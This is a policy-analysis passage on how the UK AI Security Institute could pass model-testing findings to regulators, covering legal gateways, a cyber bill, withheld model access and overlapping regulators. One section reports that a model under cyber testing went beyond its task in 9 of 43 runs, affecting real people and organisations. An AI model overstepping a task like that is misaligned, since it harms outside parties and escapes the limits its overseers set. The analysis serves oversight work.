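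Seconded staff can explain a finding in person, but the law still limits what they may share. An AISI tester on loan to the FCA is bound by the FCA's secrecy rule and remains bound after she returns. She can tell her colleagues how supervisors think but not what a particular bank told them. People sometimes treat a secondment as a way round these limits, which puts the secondee at risk of prosecution. Secondments work best in support of the other routes, because a secondee knows which gateway applies and whom to call. A secondee who helped write a finding should also stay out of any enforcement case that relies on it, or the company will question the regulator's fairness.

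A statutory gateway is the strongest route. It is the only one that can override a secrecy rule in another law, and it can protect the official who shares the information from a claim for breach of confidence. Its criminal penalty also gives companies a reason to trust the recipient. But gateways take years to create, and their lists go out of date. The gateways in the table date mainly from the early 2000s, long before any government had an institute that tested AI models, so Parliament would need to name AISI, or give it a statutory function, before most of them could apply to it.

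AISI can use more than one of these routes. For Zero Energy, it could have published the main result, briefed the Bank of England on the techniques, and relied on a memorandum to set who would reply and when. None of this needed new law, so the lack of a legal gateway is a poor excuse for not passing on its own findings.

### Counting the agreements

AISI would need a separate memorandum with each of the 13 regulators whose remit relates to AI. The regulators would also need 78 agreements among themselves (13 × 12 ÷ 2) so that any one could pass a finding on to any other, for a total of 91. A fourteenth regulator would add 14 more, one with AISI and one with each of the other regulators.

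Suppose each agreement took a lawyer on each side two weeks. The 91 agreements would then take 364 weeks, or seven years of one person's time. A single shared agreement with 14 signatories would take only 140 weeks even if each signatory spent ten weeks on it.

These figures somewhat overstate the task, because some regulators already have memoranda with each other and few findings concern all 13. A hacking result like Zero Energy mainly concerns the Bank of England, the FCA, Ofcom and the ICO, which would need four agreements with AISI and six among themselves. AISI could start with those ten agreements and add more later.

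If all 14 bodies have to approve a shared agreement, the most cautious legal department will determine how long it takes, as the DRCF found with its advice service. It would be better for AISI and two or three regulators to sign first and let others join when they are ready. The agreement also cannot replace the laws on disclosure. It would need an annex that lists, for each regulator, the secrecy rule that binds it, the gateways it can use and the contact who can approve a disclosure, so that officials don't have to work this out during an emergency.

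### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025 and Parliament has been considering, would open new gateways for sharing information about the security of essential services. The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 already cover services such as energy, transport, water and health, along with cloud computing, online marketplaces and search engines. The Bill would extend them to data centres, companies that manage other firms' IT, and critical suppliers. TechUK's *What are the key areas of focus of government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill?* counts 12 regulators that enforce the regulations. This group differs from the 13 regulators with a remit relating to AI, although Ofcom and the ICO belong to both.

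UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) describe a new two-stage process for reporting significant incidents. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident, a company would have to send its regulator its name, the service affected and brief details. Within 72 hours, it would have to send a full report with whatever it knows by then. Both would also go to the national incident response team, a role the NCSC performs. The Bill would widen the definition of an incident to include events that could do harm but have not yet done so, such as an intruder gaining administrator access and waiting. An AI agent breaking into a power company's network and stopping there would probably count as an incident.

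Digital service providers, managed service providers and data centres would also have to warn customers probably harmed by an incident, according to Business Quarter. AISI is not a listed recipient of any of these reports.

AISI might get them through the new gateways instead. DSIT's *Information sharing* (2025) describes two-way gateways between the 12 regulators and other UK public authorities, and between the regulators and government departments. The regulators could exchange information with departments to assess how well the rules work and to develop policy on cyber security, national security and data centres. AISI is part of a department and much of its testing informs that policy, so this would be the first gateway to fit it reasonably well, even though the Bill was not written with AISI in mind. Ofcom could tell AISI which techniques attackers had used against telephone companies,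 and AISI could check whether current models can carry them out alone.

Information shared through the gateways must be relevant and proportionate to the purpose, and the recipient may not pass it on for an unrelated purpose without the consent of any business it identifies. If a regulator told AISI that an agent built on a particular model had attacked a named hospital, AISI might need the hospital's consent to tell the developer, unless doing so served one of the purposes in the regulations. AISI could ask the regulator for a version that does not identify the hospital. The gateways also cover only this one field, so they would not apply to a finding about a chatbot that encourages self-harm.

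The ICO, which would supervise many more companies under the Bill, welcomed the gateways. Its *Information Commissioner's Response to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (2025) says they should spare organisations from answering several regulators' requests for the same information. The ICO also asked the government for help with coordination, including shared technology for managing information. The request is sensible, because regulators need secure systems for exchanging files as well as legal permission. The ICO would also be able to demand information from anyone likely to hold it, not only the companies it regulates. It probably could not force AISI to comply, because Acts do not usually bind the Crown without express wording. But a formal request might still help AISI, since confidentiality agreements often allow disclosures that a regulator requires.

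In October 2026 the government added AI to the Bill. On 12 October, Narayan announced plans to cover "loss-of-control" risks, in which AI systems escape human oversight, and in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) the Cabinet Office promised to look at how companies could report serious AI incidents and near misses. The government tabled its amendment a week later. Smith, who criticised the clause on inspecting AI companies, wrote that it would also let ministers require developers to test their own models, with sanctions for those that refuse. She thought the Bill could treat a developer as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model, and objected that Parliament had very little time to examine such a broad power.

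If ministers use the power, a finding from AISI would be an obvious reason to order a developer to retest a model. Reports of near misses could help AISI even more, because it would learn what agents do outside its simulations. How much it learns will depend on how later regulations define an incident. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks, who warned that companies often discover breaches by AI agents months after they happen. The 24-hour limit does not help in such cases, because it starts when the company becomes aware of the breach.

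Another October change restricts the sharing of information abroad to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand (Telecompaper). AISI's American and Australian counterparts are therefore eligible, but Japan's institute is not, so AISI could not count on this route to tell it about an incident at a British power company.

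At the start of December 2026, the Bill was close to becoming law. Peers had defeated the government twice in October, voting for regular reviews of the legislation and for a register of foreign powers that threaten British cyber security (Martin, 2026, *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). When the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, Labour MPs voted down a Conservative-backed change to one of them by 278 votes to 93 (Ayes and Noes, 2026, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)*). The Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December. The Bill can receive Royal Assent only when both houses agree on the same text, and each can send amendments back to the other until then.

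The information-sharing measures start two months after Royal Assent. If that came just before Christmas, AISI could start using the gateways in late February 2027. Martin reported that the Bill had been in development for more than five years, so Parliament may not write a gateway for AISI's other findings soon.

### When the block is political

Findings can also go unpublished when no law prevents their release. In 2026 CAISSI, the US testing centre, stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress began asking why its safety reports on particular AI systems had ended, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously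 to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

The centre was in a weak position to resist. It gets $10 million a year, which the Associated Press put at about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST, the centre's parent agency, has also served as its acting director.

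Critics of the new reporting line fear that officials could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, but a better-funded centre would be of little use to the FTC or a state attorney general if it shared its findings only with the White House. There is no evidence so far that the White House has altered a finding, but the evidence that findings have stopped reaching the public is much stronger, and this has a similar effect on regulators.

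The need to protect company secrets does not explain why the centre stopped publishing its reports, because the US Trade Secrets Act already applied when it was publishing them. Under that law, federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authorisation face up to a year in prison and the loss of their jobs. The centre has still released a draft guide to uplift studies, but the guide only explains how to run one, whereas the reports described what a particular model could do.

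An informal reporting line also makes it harder to find out what happened. Americans can use the US Freedom of Information Act to request records from the Commerce Department, but the Act doesn't cover the president's closest staff. If advice is given by telephone or goes to an office the Act doesn't cover, there may be no record that anyone can request.

AISI could face the same problem. It now belongs to the prime minister's office, no law obliges it to publish, and a minister who disliked a finding could delay it without breaking any rule. The gateways would not help, because they permit officials to share information but do not require it. British regulators have some protection that CAISSI's audience lacks, because Ofcom, the FCA and the others are independent of ministers and can write to AISI to ask for a result. A refusal would be on record, and a parliamentary committee could ask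 about it.

AISI can make interference harder by establishing its practices while nobody objects to them. It could commit to publishing a report on every major model within a fixed number of days of the model's release, so that a missing report would be obvious. Congress noticed the American halt because the centre had previously published. If the centre had only briefed agencies in private, hardly anyone would have known the briefings had stopped.

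AISI could also send findings to regulators and ministers at the same time, and run some tests jointly with regulators, so that regulators hold their own copies of the results. A minister who wanted to suppress the results would then have to ask an independent regulator to do so. The strongest protection would be a legal duty to give relevant findings to regulators within a set time, with exceptions for national security. A government with a majority could repeal this duty, but only through a public vote.

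## Keeping developers' cooperation when findings may lead to enforcement

AISI needs Anthropic's goodwill, but on 4 August 2026 it published an unflattering report on Claude Mythos 5, a model Anthropic had let it test. AISI had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Four weeks after AISI's report, Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.1, without letting AISI test it first.

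Anthropic probably had another reason for this, but any institute that relies on voluntary access has to worry about the same sequence. Developers may stop offering their models if AISI's results lead to fines, but if AISI never passes results on, regulators will go on acting without them. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* promised that the institute's research would provide tools for regulation, so the government did not intend for regulators to go without its results.

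### The case for keeping testing and enforcement apart

Developers voluntarily give AISI things they would rarely give a regulator, such as unreleased models, versions without safeguards, and time with engineers who can explain an odd result. A company that expects its answers to be used in a penalty notice will send every question to its lawyers and hand over as little as it can. AISI would then lose the work that probably prevents the most harm, because developers can fix a weakness before release, whereas a fine usually comes long after people have been hurt. Other developers would also notice how AISI had treated that company. Regulators can demand information themselves and build a case without AISI's help.

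The argument is right about incentives, but most of AISI's findings do not expose the developer to a penalty, because most legal duties fall on deployers. The conflict arises mainly where the developer itself answers to a regulator, for example to the ICO over personal data or to Ofcom over a chatbot. Regulators also cannot demand information about a problem they do not know about.

The number of tests AISI can expect to lose by passing on a finding depends on how likely developers are to stop cooperating. AISI had tested more than 30 models by spring 2026, or roughly 12 a year. If four developers each supplied a quarter of them, losing one developer for a year would mean three fewer tests. If passing on a finding had a one-in-ten chance of causing this, the expected loss would be about a third of a test, or a little over one test if all four developers left together. These figures are only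 illustrative, but they suggest that AISI should pass on a serious finding about a product already in use, and think harder about a minor one.

Nobody knows the real probability, because no regulator has publicly fined a developer on the strength of an AISI finding.

### Which developers have limited access

Developers have limited AISI's access several times, and none of them publicly gave fear of enforcement as the reason.

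In April 2024, Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without letting AISI test them first. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies facing separate procedures in each country and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. A month later, a Commons committee called the lack of access to future models a "major concern", according to Research Professional News. In 2025, Google DeepMind gave AISI its Gemini 2.5 Pro model only after the public release.

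Clegg complained about repeated work, which AISI can reduce by sharing methods and results with its American counterpart. The most serious interruption, in September 2026, had a different cause.

### The September 2026 withholding

Over several months, the US government became more involved in deciding who could use American models. In May, it announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and said it had updated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). In June, it placed temporary export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and asked OpenAI to limit its next release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff this was "not our preferred long term model" (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). By the summer, companies also needed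 government approval for their early-access partners, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, although the White House called the scheme voluntary.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that the company had left AISI out of its pre-release testing for the first time. Similar organisations in the United States did get access. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

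Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and defended the request on the grounds that "they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Anthropic declined to comment, but said in its launch announcement that it was working with the US government to widen access. It is unclear whether OpenAI withheld anything, though AISI did report on GPT-6 Astra that month.

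On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the reversal followed private lobbying by Narayan, the AI minister, and restored access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

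Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which matches the time between the two press reports. Counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1, it lasted 40 days.

The episode is weak evidence for separating testing from enforcement. The pressure came from a government, the stated reason was American security, and nobody mentioned fines. AISI could have kept every result from British regulators and still lost access. Retaliation for the August report is possible but unlikely, because the request covered OpenAI too and Anthropic published its own analysis of the incident on 23 October, alongside a further AISI report. A month after access returned, AISI was testing OpenAI's unreleased GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's cooperation also survived the bad publicity, though a fine might do more damage.

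The episode also shows that a developer may put its own government's wishes before AISI's. A minister solved the problem this time, but AISI cannot count on that happening again. MLex reported that the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, citing US restrictions on advanced models, had similarly warned that even allies could cut the UK off. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI put more effort into work that does not need early access, such as research on how to identify and trace AI agents. Work on open-weight models is also safe from a loss of access, and the planned US review covers only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026).

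### What testers may publish

AISI has not published its access agreements. The US institute's 2024 agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release. The British government has published general memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These are voluntary and also cover matters such as the use of AI in public services, so the government is seeking these companies as suppliers and investors while its institute tests their products.

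More is known about the terms for private evaluators. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The four evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

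Even narrow redactions can remove important evidence. In METR's published November assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That may have justified withholding the evidence from competitors, but not from a regulator bound by secrecy law.

If AISI obtains a clause that lets it share results with regulators in confidence, the clause should cover the full report, with redactions only in the public version. AISI should also limit any delay in sharing results to a fixed number of days and allow no delay where lives are at risk. Otherwise, a developer could hold back a finding until it has replaced the model.

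### The cyber centre's agreement with the ICO

The NCSC has faced the same dilemma. It helps companies that hackers have attacked, and those companies may fear that the ICO will fine them for poor security. In September 2023, the two bodies signed a memorandum of understanding to deal with this. It works as follows:

1. A company that has suffered an attack asks the NCSC for help and can speak frankly.
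2. The NCSC does not pass the company's information to the ICO unless the company consents.
3. The ICO encourages companies to work with the NCSC, and undertook to look at how it could show that doing so reduces penalties.
4. Where both are involved in an incident, they coordinate so that the ICO's questions do not get in the way of the repair work.

The ICO has given some of the promised credit. In March 2025, it fined Advanced, a software supplier to the NHS, £3.07 million, about half the £6.09 million it had first proposed. That October, it fined Capita, an outsourcing company, £14 million instead of £45 million. In both cases the ICO listed engagement with the NCSC among its reasons for the reduction, but it also counted other steps the companies had taken, and both agreed to settle, so it is impossible to say how much of each reduction was due to cooperation.

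The consent rule would work much less well for AISI. A company that suffers a serious personal data breach must normally tell the ICO within 72 hours, so refusing consent only keeps the details held by the NCSC from the ICO. Developers have no similar duty to report most AISI findings, so if AISI needed consent, a developer could keep a finding from regulators by refusing.

Ofcom and the FCA already consider how far a company has cooperated with them when they set a fine, and they could also reduce fines for companies that cooperate with AISI. They should publish the size of the discount, because a company is unlikely to change its behaviour for a benefit it cannot estimate.

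### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the scheme in 1976. NASA staff read each report, remove the names and publish the lessons. The FAA may not use the reports for enforcement, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, even if the FAA learns of it by other means. The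 protection does not cover crimes or accidents, which NASA refers to the authorities. The scheme has received more than two million reports.

This is good evidence that people disclose more to a body that, like AISI, cannot punish them. Two differences limit the comparison. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, and a regulator could easily guess which one a report described. The FAA also licenses pilots and inspects aircraft whether or not anyone reports, so the scheme supplements strong regulation. If British regulators agreed to ignore AISI's findings, in many cases they would have no other evidence to act on.

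A weaker protection would suit AI better. A regulator could use a finding to decide what to investigate but would have to prove any breach with evidence it gathered itself. The developer would know that its frank answers to AISI could not appear in a penalty notice. The regulator would lose little, because a test finding about a model rarely proves a breach by itself.

### A list of findings AISI must always pass on

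Doctors in England keep patients' records confidential but must report certain diseases, such as measles, to the authorities. Patients still see doctors, partly because the list is short and public and the doctor has no choice. AISI could publish a similar list, for example:

- a model harmed real people or systems during a test;
- a product on sale endangers life, and the developer has not fixed it within 30 days;
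- a developer's public claim about safety contradicts AISI's results;
- regulated firms need to defend themselves against a new ability.

The third item responds to a weakness identified by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The Mythos 5 incident would come under the first item. A rule would have been useful there because AISI itself had left the internet connection on, and an institute may hesitate to report a problem it helped cause.

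For findings on the list, AISI would tell the developer first, give it a few days to correct errors, then send the finding to the regulator with the developer's reply. AISI could ask for the developer's consent before sharing anything else about it, as the NCSC does. Developers would know the rules before they handed over a model, and AISI would not have to decide each time whether to risk its relationship with a developer.

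A developer might withhold a model from AISI if it expects the model to do badly. AISI can discourage this by publicly naming major models that it asked for and did not get. Customers, journalists and MPs could then ask the company why. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has already questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about how they work with AISI (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

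### What a legal right of access would change

The same committee lists the lack of statutory powers over model access as one of the gaps in the UK's framework. With such powers, AISI could pass on a finding without fearing that the developer would withhold its next model.

The power would not have prevented the September episode, however. A British law cannot lift an American export restriction, and a developer facing conflicting demands from the two governments could delay its model's UK release. The power would be most useful against a company not bound by such a restriction.

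Developers might also become less candid. A law can force a company to hand over a model, but forcing an engineer to mention a weakness nobody has asked about is much harder. Parliament would also need to write the level of access into the law, because a reluctant company would argue for black-box access, which only lets testers send the model prompts and read its replies. White-box access lets them examine its inner workings. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, published by the defence think tank RUSI, recommends standard terms for black-box, grey-box and white-box access.

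Banking suggests that firms can be open with regulators even when disclosure is compulsory. The FCA requires firms to deal with it openly and to tell it anything it would reasonably expect to know, and banks still talk to their supervisors regularly. Banks have a strong reason to cooperate because they need the regulator's permission to operate. AI developers don't need such permission, and the UK is a small part of their market, so AISI should expect them to be less frank than banks are.

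AISI would do best with a power that it uses only when a developer refuses access. Parliament could also bar regulators from using as evidence any information a developer shares beyond what the law requires, unless the developer lied or hid a danger to life. Developers would then have a reason to keep sharing more than the minimum.

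## Dealing with overlapping regulators and repeated work

In 2017 hackers stole data on millions of British people from the credit reference company Equifax. The ICO fined the company's British arm £500,000 in September 2018. The FCA investigated the same breach under financial services rules and fined the British arm £11.2 million in October 2023. Each regulator had good legal grounds, but the company faced two investigations over one theft, and the larger fine came six years after the breach.

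Repeated work is the mildest problem that overlapping regulators cause. They may also make demands that are hard for a company to meet at once. For example, one may want a website to check users' ages thoroughly while another wants it to collect as little personal data as possible. Regulators may compete for a case that will bring publicity, and the one that gets it may not have the best powers to deal with it. Or each may assume that another is handling the case. That is the worst outcome for AISI and the hardest to detect, because nobody records a decision to leave a matter to someone else.

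The laws cause much of this. Parliament gives each regulator its own aims, and a court can overturn a decision made for some other purpose. The CMA cannot block a change to a web browser because it harms privacy, and the ICO cannot permit an unlawful use of data because it helps small advertisers compete. Parliament sometimes tells a regulator to consider another regulator's concerns, as it did in 2025 when it required the ICO to have regard to competition and innovation. Such requirements can create new overlaps. The Online Safety Act requires online services to consider users' privacy when they choose safety measures, so Ofcom now enforces a privacy duty too.

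Regulators do have wide discretion over which cases to take up and when. Most of the tools for settling overlaps depend on it.

### Joint statements

The weakest tool is a joint statement, in which regulators explain how firms can comply with two laws at once. It is quick to produce, and no regulator gives up any power.

Ofcom and the ICO have taken this furthest. Their *Online Safety and Data Protection* (2024) sets out a procedure for their supervisors. Staff keep a list of shared themes, such as age checks and recommendation algorithms, and identify companies that currently interest both regulators. They routinely exchange the dates and deadlines of information requests to those companies, and the dates and subjects of meetings with them, without telling the company each time.

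This should stop both regulators from sending a company long questionnaires in the same week. But the routine exchange leaves out the content of the requests, and staff decide case by case whether to share more. If AISI sent a finding only to Ofcom, the ICO might learn only that Ofcom was talking to a certain company about content moderation.

On 25 March 2026, Ofcom and the ICO published a further joint statement, on age checks (Ofcom's *Online safety and data protection* (2024), since updated). The law firm RPC's *Ofcom and ICO joint statement on age assurance* (2026) reports that asking users to state their own age is not enough, and that whatever method a service chooses must satisfy both laws, so firms no longer have to guess which regulator's rules to put first.

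Statements aren't useful when they are too general to decide a case. According to the DRCF, the ICO and the CMA announced in March 2025 that their laws support both open and closed releases of foundation models. That reassures developers, but it wouldn't help the two regulators decide which of them should act on a harmful open model.

### An agreed lead regulator and Google's browser

Regulators can also agree that one of them will take the lead on an issue while the others contribute. The CMA did this with the ICO when Google planned to remove third-party cookies from its Chrome browser. These cookies let advertisers follow people from one website to another, so removing them promised more privacy. It would also have deprived Google's advertising rivals of information that Google could still collect.

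The CMA opened an investigation in January 2021 because it suspected Google of abusing its dominant position. On 11 February 2022 the CMA accepted legally binding commitments from Google to involve both the CMA and the ICO in designing the replacement technology, to consult other companies and not to favour its own advertising business. Stephen Bonner of the ICO (2022) welcomed the deal, arguing that privacy and competition "have to be considered together".

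In July 2024 Google then proposed to let users choose whether to keep the cookies, and in April 2025 it dropped that idea and left the cookies as they were. AdExchanger's *The CMA wants updated Privacy Sandbox commitments from Google by next month* reports that the ICO was "far from enthused" by the first change. Google asked the CMA to release it from the commitments. All 15 respondents to the CMA's consultation objected, and several feared that Google would change its mind again. The CMA (2025) released Google on 17 October 2025, reasoning that its competition concerns had depended on the plan to remove cookies. Google announced the same day that it would retire several of the replacement tools.

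The arrangement worked well for competition, since Google did not shut out its rivals. Privacy gained much less, because Google still had the cookies in place more than three and a half years later. The CMA could hardly have prevented this, as competition law did not allow it to hold Google to a privacy improvement for its own sake. The ICO's say in the design came from a competition remedy and ended with it, but the ICO still had its own powers over cookies. A regulator that lets another take the lead should be ready to use its own powers if the lead regulator closes the case.

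A slow or lenient lead regulator can also be a problem. Under EU data protection law, the authority in the country where a company has its main European base leads, but the others can object to its proposed decisions. The European Data Protection Board, made up of all the national authorities, settles disputes. In 2021 the Irish authority proposed to fine WhatsApp no more than €50 million. Other authorities objected, the Board ruled on the dispute, and the fine rose to €225 million. British regulators that agree on a lead informally have no such procedure.

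### A duty to consult and the Meta case

A legal duty to consult is firmer, because a company can challenge a decision if the regulator skipped the consultation. For instance, Ofcom must consult the ICO when it prepares codes under the Online Safety Act.

The EU's Court of Justice set out the most detailed version in a case about Meta. In February 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, banned the company, then called Facebook, from combining users' data from different sources without their consent. Its reasoning relied partly on EU data protection law, which other authorities enforce, and Meta appealed. On 4 July 2023 the Court ruled that a competition authority may find a breach of data protection law if it needs to do so to establish an abuse of dominance. The EU's fundamental rights agency reproduces the ruling in FRA's *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023). The competition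 authority has to proceed as follows:

1. It checks whether a data protection authority has already ruled on the same or similar terms of use. If so, it cannot depart from that ruling.
2. It must consult the data protection authority if it is unsure what the ruling covers, if that authority is examining the terms, or if nobody has examined them and they appear unlawful.
3. It may have to wait for the data protection authority's decision before it starts its own assessment.
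4. If the data protection authority does not object, or does not reply within a reasonable time, it may go on with its case.

The fourth rule is the most useful for AI findings, because a regulator that does not reply cannot hold up the others. The third can cause long delays because the Court did not define a reasonable time. Parona (2024), in *The Meta Platform Case*, also criticises the lack of administrative procedures for the cooperation the Court required. Two authorities could spend months disagreeing over whether one of them had replied.

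Meta gave users more control over how it combines their data. The Bundeskartellamt closed the case on 10 October 2024 (Bundeskartellamt's *Facebook proceeding concluded* (2024)), and Meta withdrew its appeal, which made the 2019 decision final. The case closed more than five and a half years after that decision, and litigation caused much of the delay.

A commentary in the journal *European Papers*, *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, argues that the same reasoning could apply to the European Commission. The ruling does not bind British regulators, because the Court relied on a duty of cooperation in the EU treaties and ruled after the UK had left. They could still write similar rules into a memorandum and replace "a reasonable time" with a set number of days.

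### Shared powers with rules for dividing cases

Parliament sometimes gives several regulators the same power and adds a rule for dividing the cases. The CMA shares its main competition powers with the FCA, Ofcom and several others. They have to agree on who will take a case, and the CMA decides if they cannot. The others then cannot use those powers on that case. Similarly, in bank supervision, the Prudential Regulation Authority can stop the FCA from taking an action that would threaten financial stability.

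These rules work because someone can settle disputes between regulators, which is what the Lords committee wanted for the DRCF in 2021. But each rule applies only within one area of law. The competition rules don't cover how the FCA and the ICO should divide responsibility for a finding about a chatbot, because the two would be enforcing different Acts. Parliament would need years to write a rule for every combination of laws, and it would have to guess which overlaps AI will create.

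### Joint investigations and the Grok case

In a joint investigation, regulators gather the evidence once and share it. The ICO and Canada's privacy commissioner investigated the DNA-testing company 23andMe together after a data breach. In June 2025 the ICO fined the company £2.31 million, while the Canadian commissioner had no power to fine it. The two regulators enforce similar laws, which helped.

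Joint investigations by regulators from different fields are much rarer. In *Collaborative Oversight*, Cramer studied the DRCF and its four foreign counterparts and found that none had yet regulated anything jointly.

In the Grok case, British regulators instead opened separate investigations. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 about sexualised images of real people, including children, and opened its investigation a week later (Ofcom (2026)). The ICO opened its own on 3 February. The trade publication MLex called the two investigations parallel but differently scoped in *X, X.AI face parallel UK probes over Grok* (Figueiredo (2026)). Ofcom is examining whether X protected its users. The ICO is investigating whether X and xAI, which develops Grok, used personal data lawfully and built in enough safeguards.

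The overlap helped here, because the ICO could ask how xAI had developed and deployed the standalone Grok service, which was largely outside Ofcom's remit. If the two regulators had agreed that only Ofcom would investigate, xAI's handling of personal data might not have been examined.

Parallel cases are slow, though, and X has to answer to both regulators. In October, Ofcom found that some accounts without age checks could still see pornography on X under certain conditions. X fixed this, and Ofcom set aside its questions about children to concentrate on illegal content, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Nine months after it opened, the investigation had not reached a provisional decision. Advanced Television reported that the ICO has declined to comment until it finishes.

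A joint investigation might have saved some work, but the regulators would have needed a legal basis for sharing each piece of evidence. A mistake by one regulator could also have given X grounds to challenge both cases. Regulators should probably investigate jointly only when they need the same evidence from the same company.

### Who tests models and AI products

Regulators can also repeat each other's tests. Ofcom ran its own tests of Grok in February and March 2026, using accounts and devices it controlled (Digital Policy Alert, *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*, 2026). Many other bodies now test AI.

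| Body | What it tests or contributes |
|---|---|
| AISI and CAISSI | Abilities and safeguards of frontier models, often before release |
| EU AI Office | General-purpose models, with legal power to demand access |
| NCSC | Advice on cyber tests, and information on real attacks to compare with them |
| NIST and other standards bodies | Methods for testing, such as the draft guide to uplift studies |
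| FCA | Financial firms' AI systems in use with real customers |
| MHRA | AI medical devices, with their manufacturers |
| Ofcom | Online services, including those under investigation |
| ICO | How developers and suppliers handle personal data |
| Private evaluators, such as METR and Irregular | Models, by agreement with the developer |

There is less duplication than the length of the list suggests, because the MHRA would learn little about a skin cancer app from a test of a hacking model. Work overlaps mainly in two places. In the few days before a model's release, AISI, CAISI and private evaluators often want to measure the same abilities, and the AI Office may too. After release, several regulators may each test products built on the same model for a weakness that comes from the model itself.

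### Accepting each other's results

Chemical regulators solved a similar problem in 1981. Under an OECD agreement, if a laboratory tests a chemical by the agreed methods and passes quality inspections, other member countries must accept its data. Each country can still draw its own conclusions, so one can ban a chemical that another allows on the same evidence. The OECD estimates that this saves governments and companies more than €309 million a year.

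British regulators could treat AISI's results in the same way. The FCA and the ICO would both accept that a model did something in a given share of attempts, and each would decide what that meant under its own law. Neither would have to approve the other's interpretation, a requirement that slowed down the DRCF's advice service.

To accept a result, a regulator needs to know that the testers used an agreed model version, safeguard setting, set of tools, budget and marking method. AISI's Inspect software makes this easier to check by keeping a detailed log of each run. An Inspect test has a set of tasks, a procedure for running the model on them and a scorer that marks the answers. A regulator that disagrees with the marking can often rescore the logged answers without running the model again. For example, if AISI counted a reply as harmful only when it contained complete instructions, Ofcom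 could apply a stricter standard to the same replies.

Most of the saving comes from sharing the test itself. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would cost about $2,000 at the median price, but AISI took five months to build the network, and any other body that built its own would repeat that work. A developer might train a model on a public test and spoil it, so AISI would have to lend some tests under a memorandum instead of publishing them.

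Institutes can also test together. In late 2024 AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. This spared the developers two separate requests, which Meta had complained about earlier that year.

### Why some repetition is useful

Regulators can accept too much of another body's work. European aviation authorities relied heavily on the American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the European regulator carried out its own review and test flights before it let the aircraft return to service.

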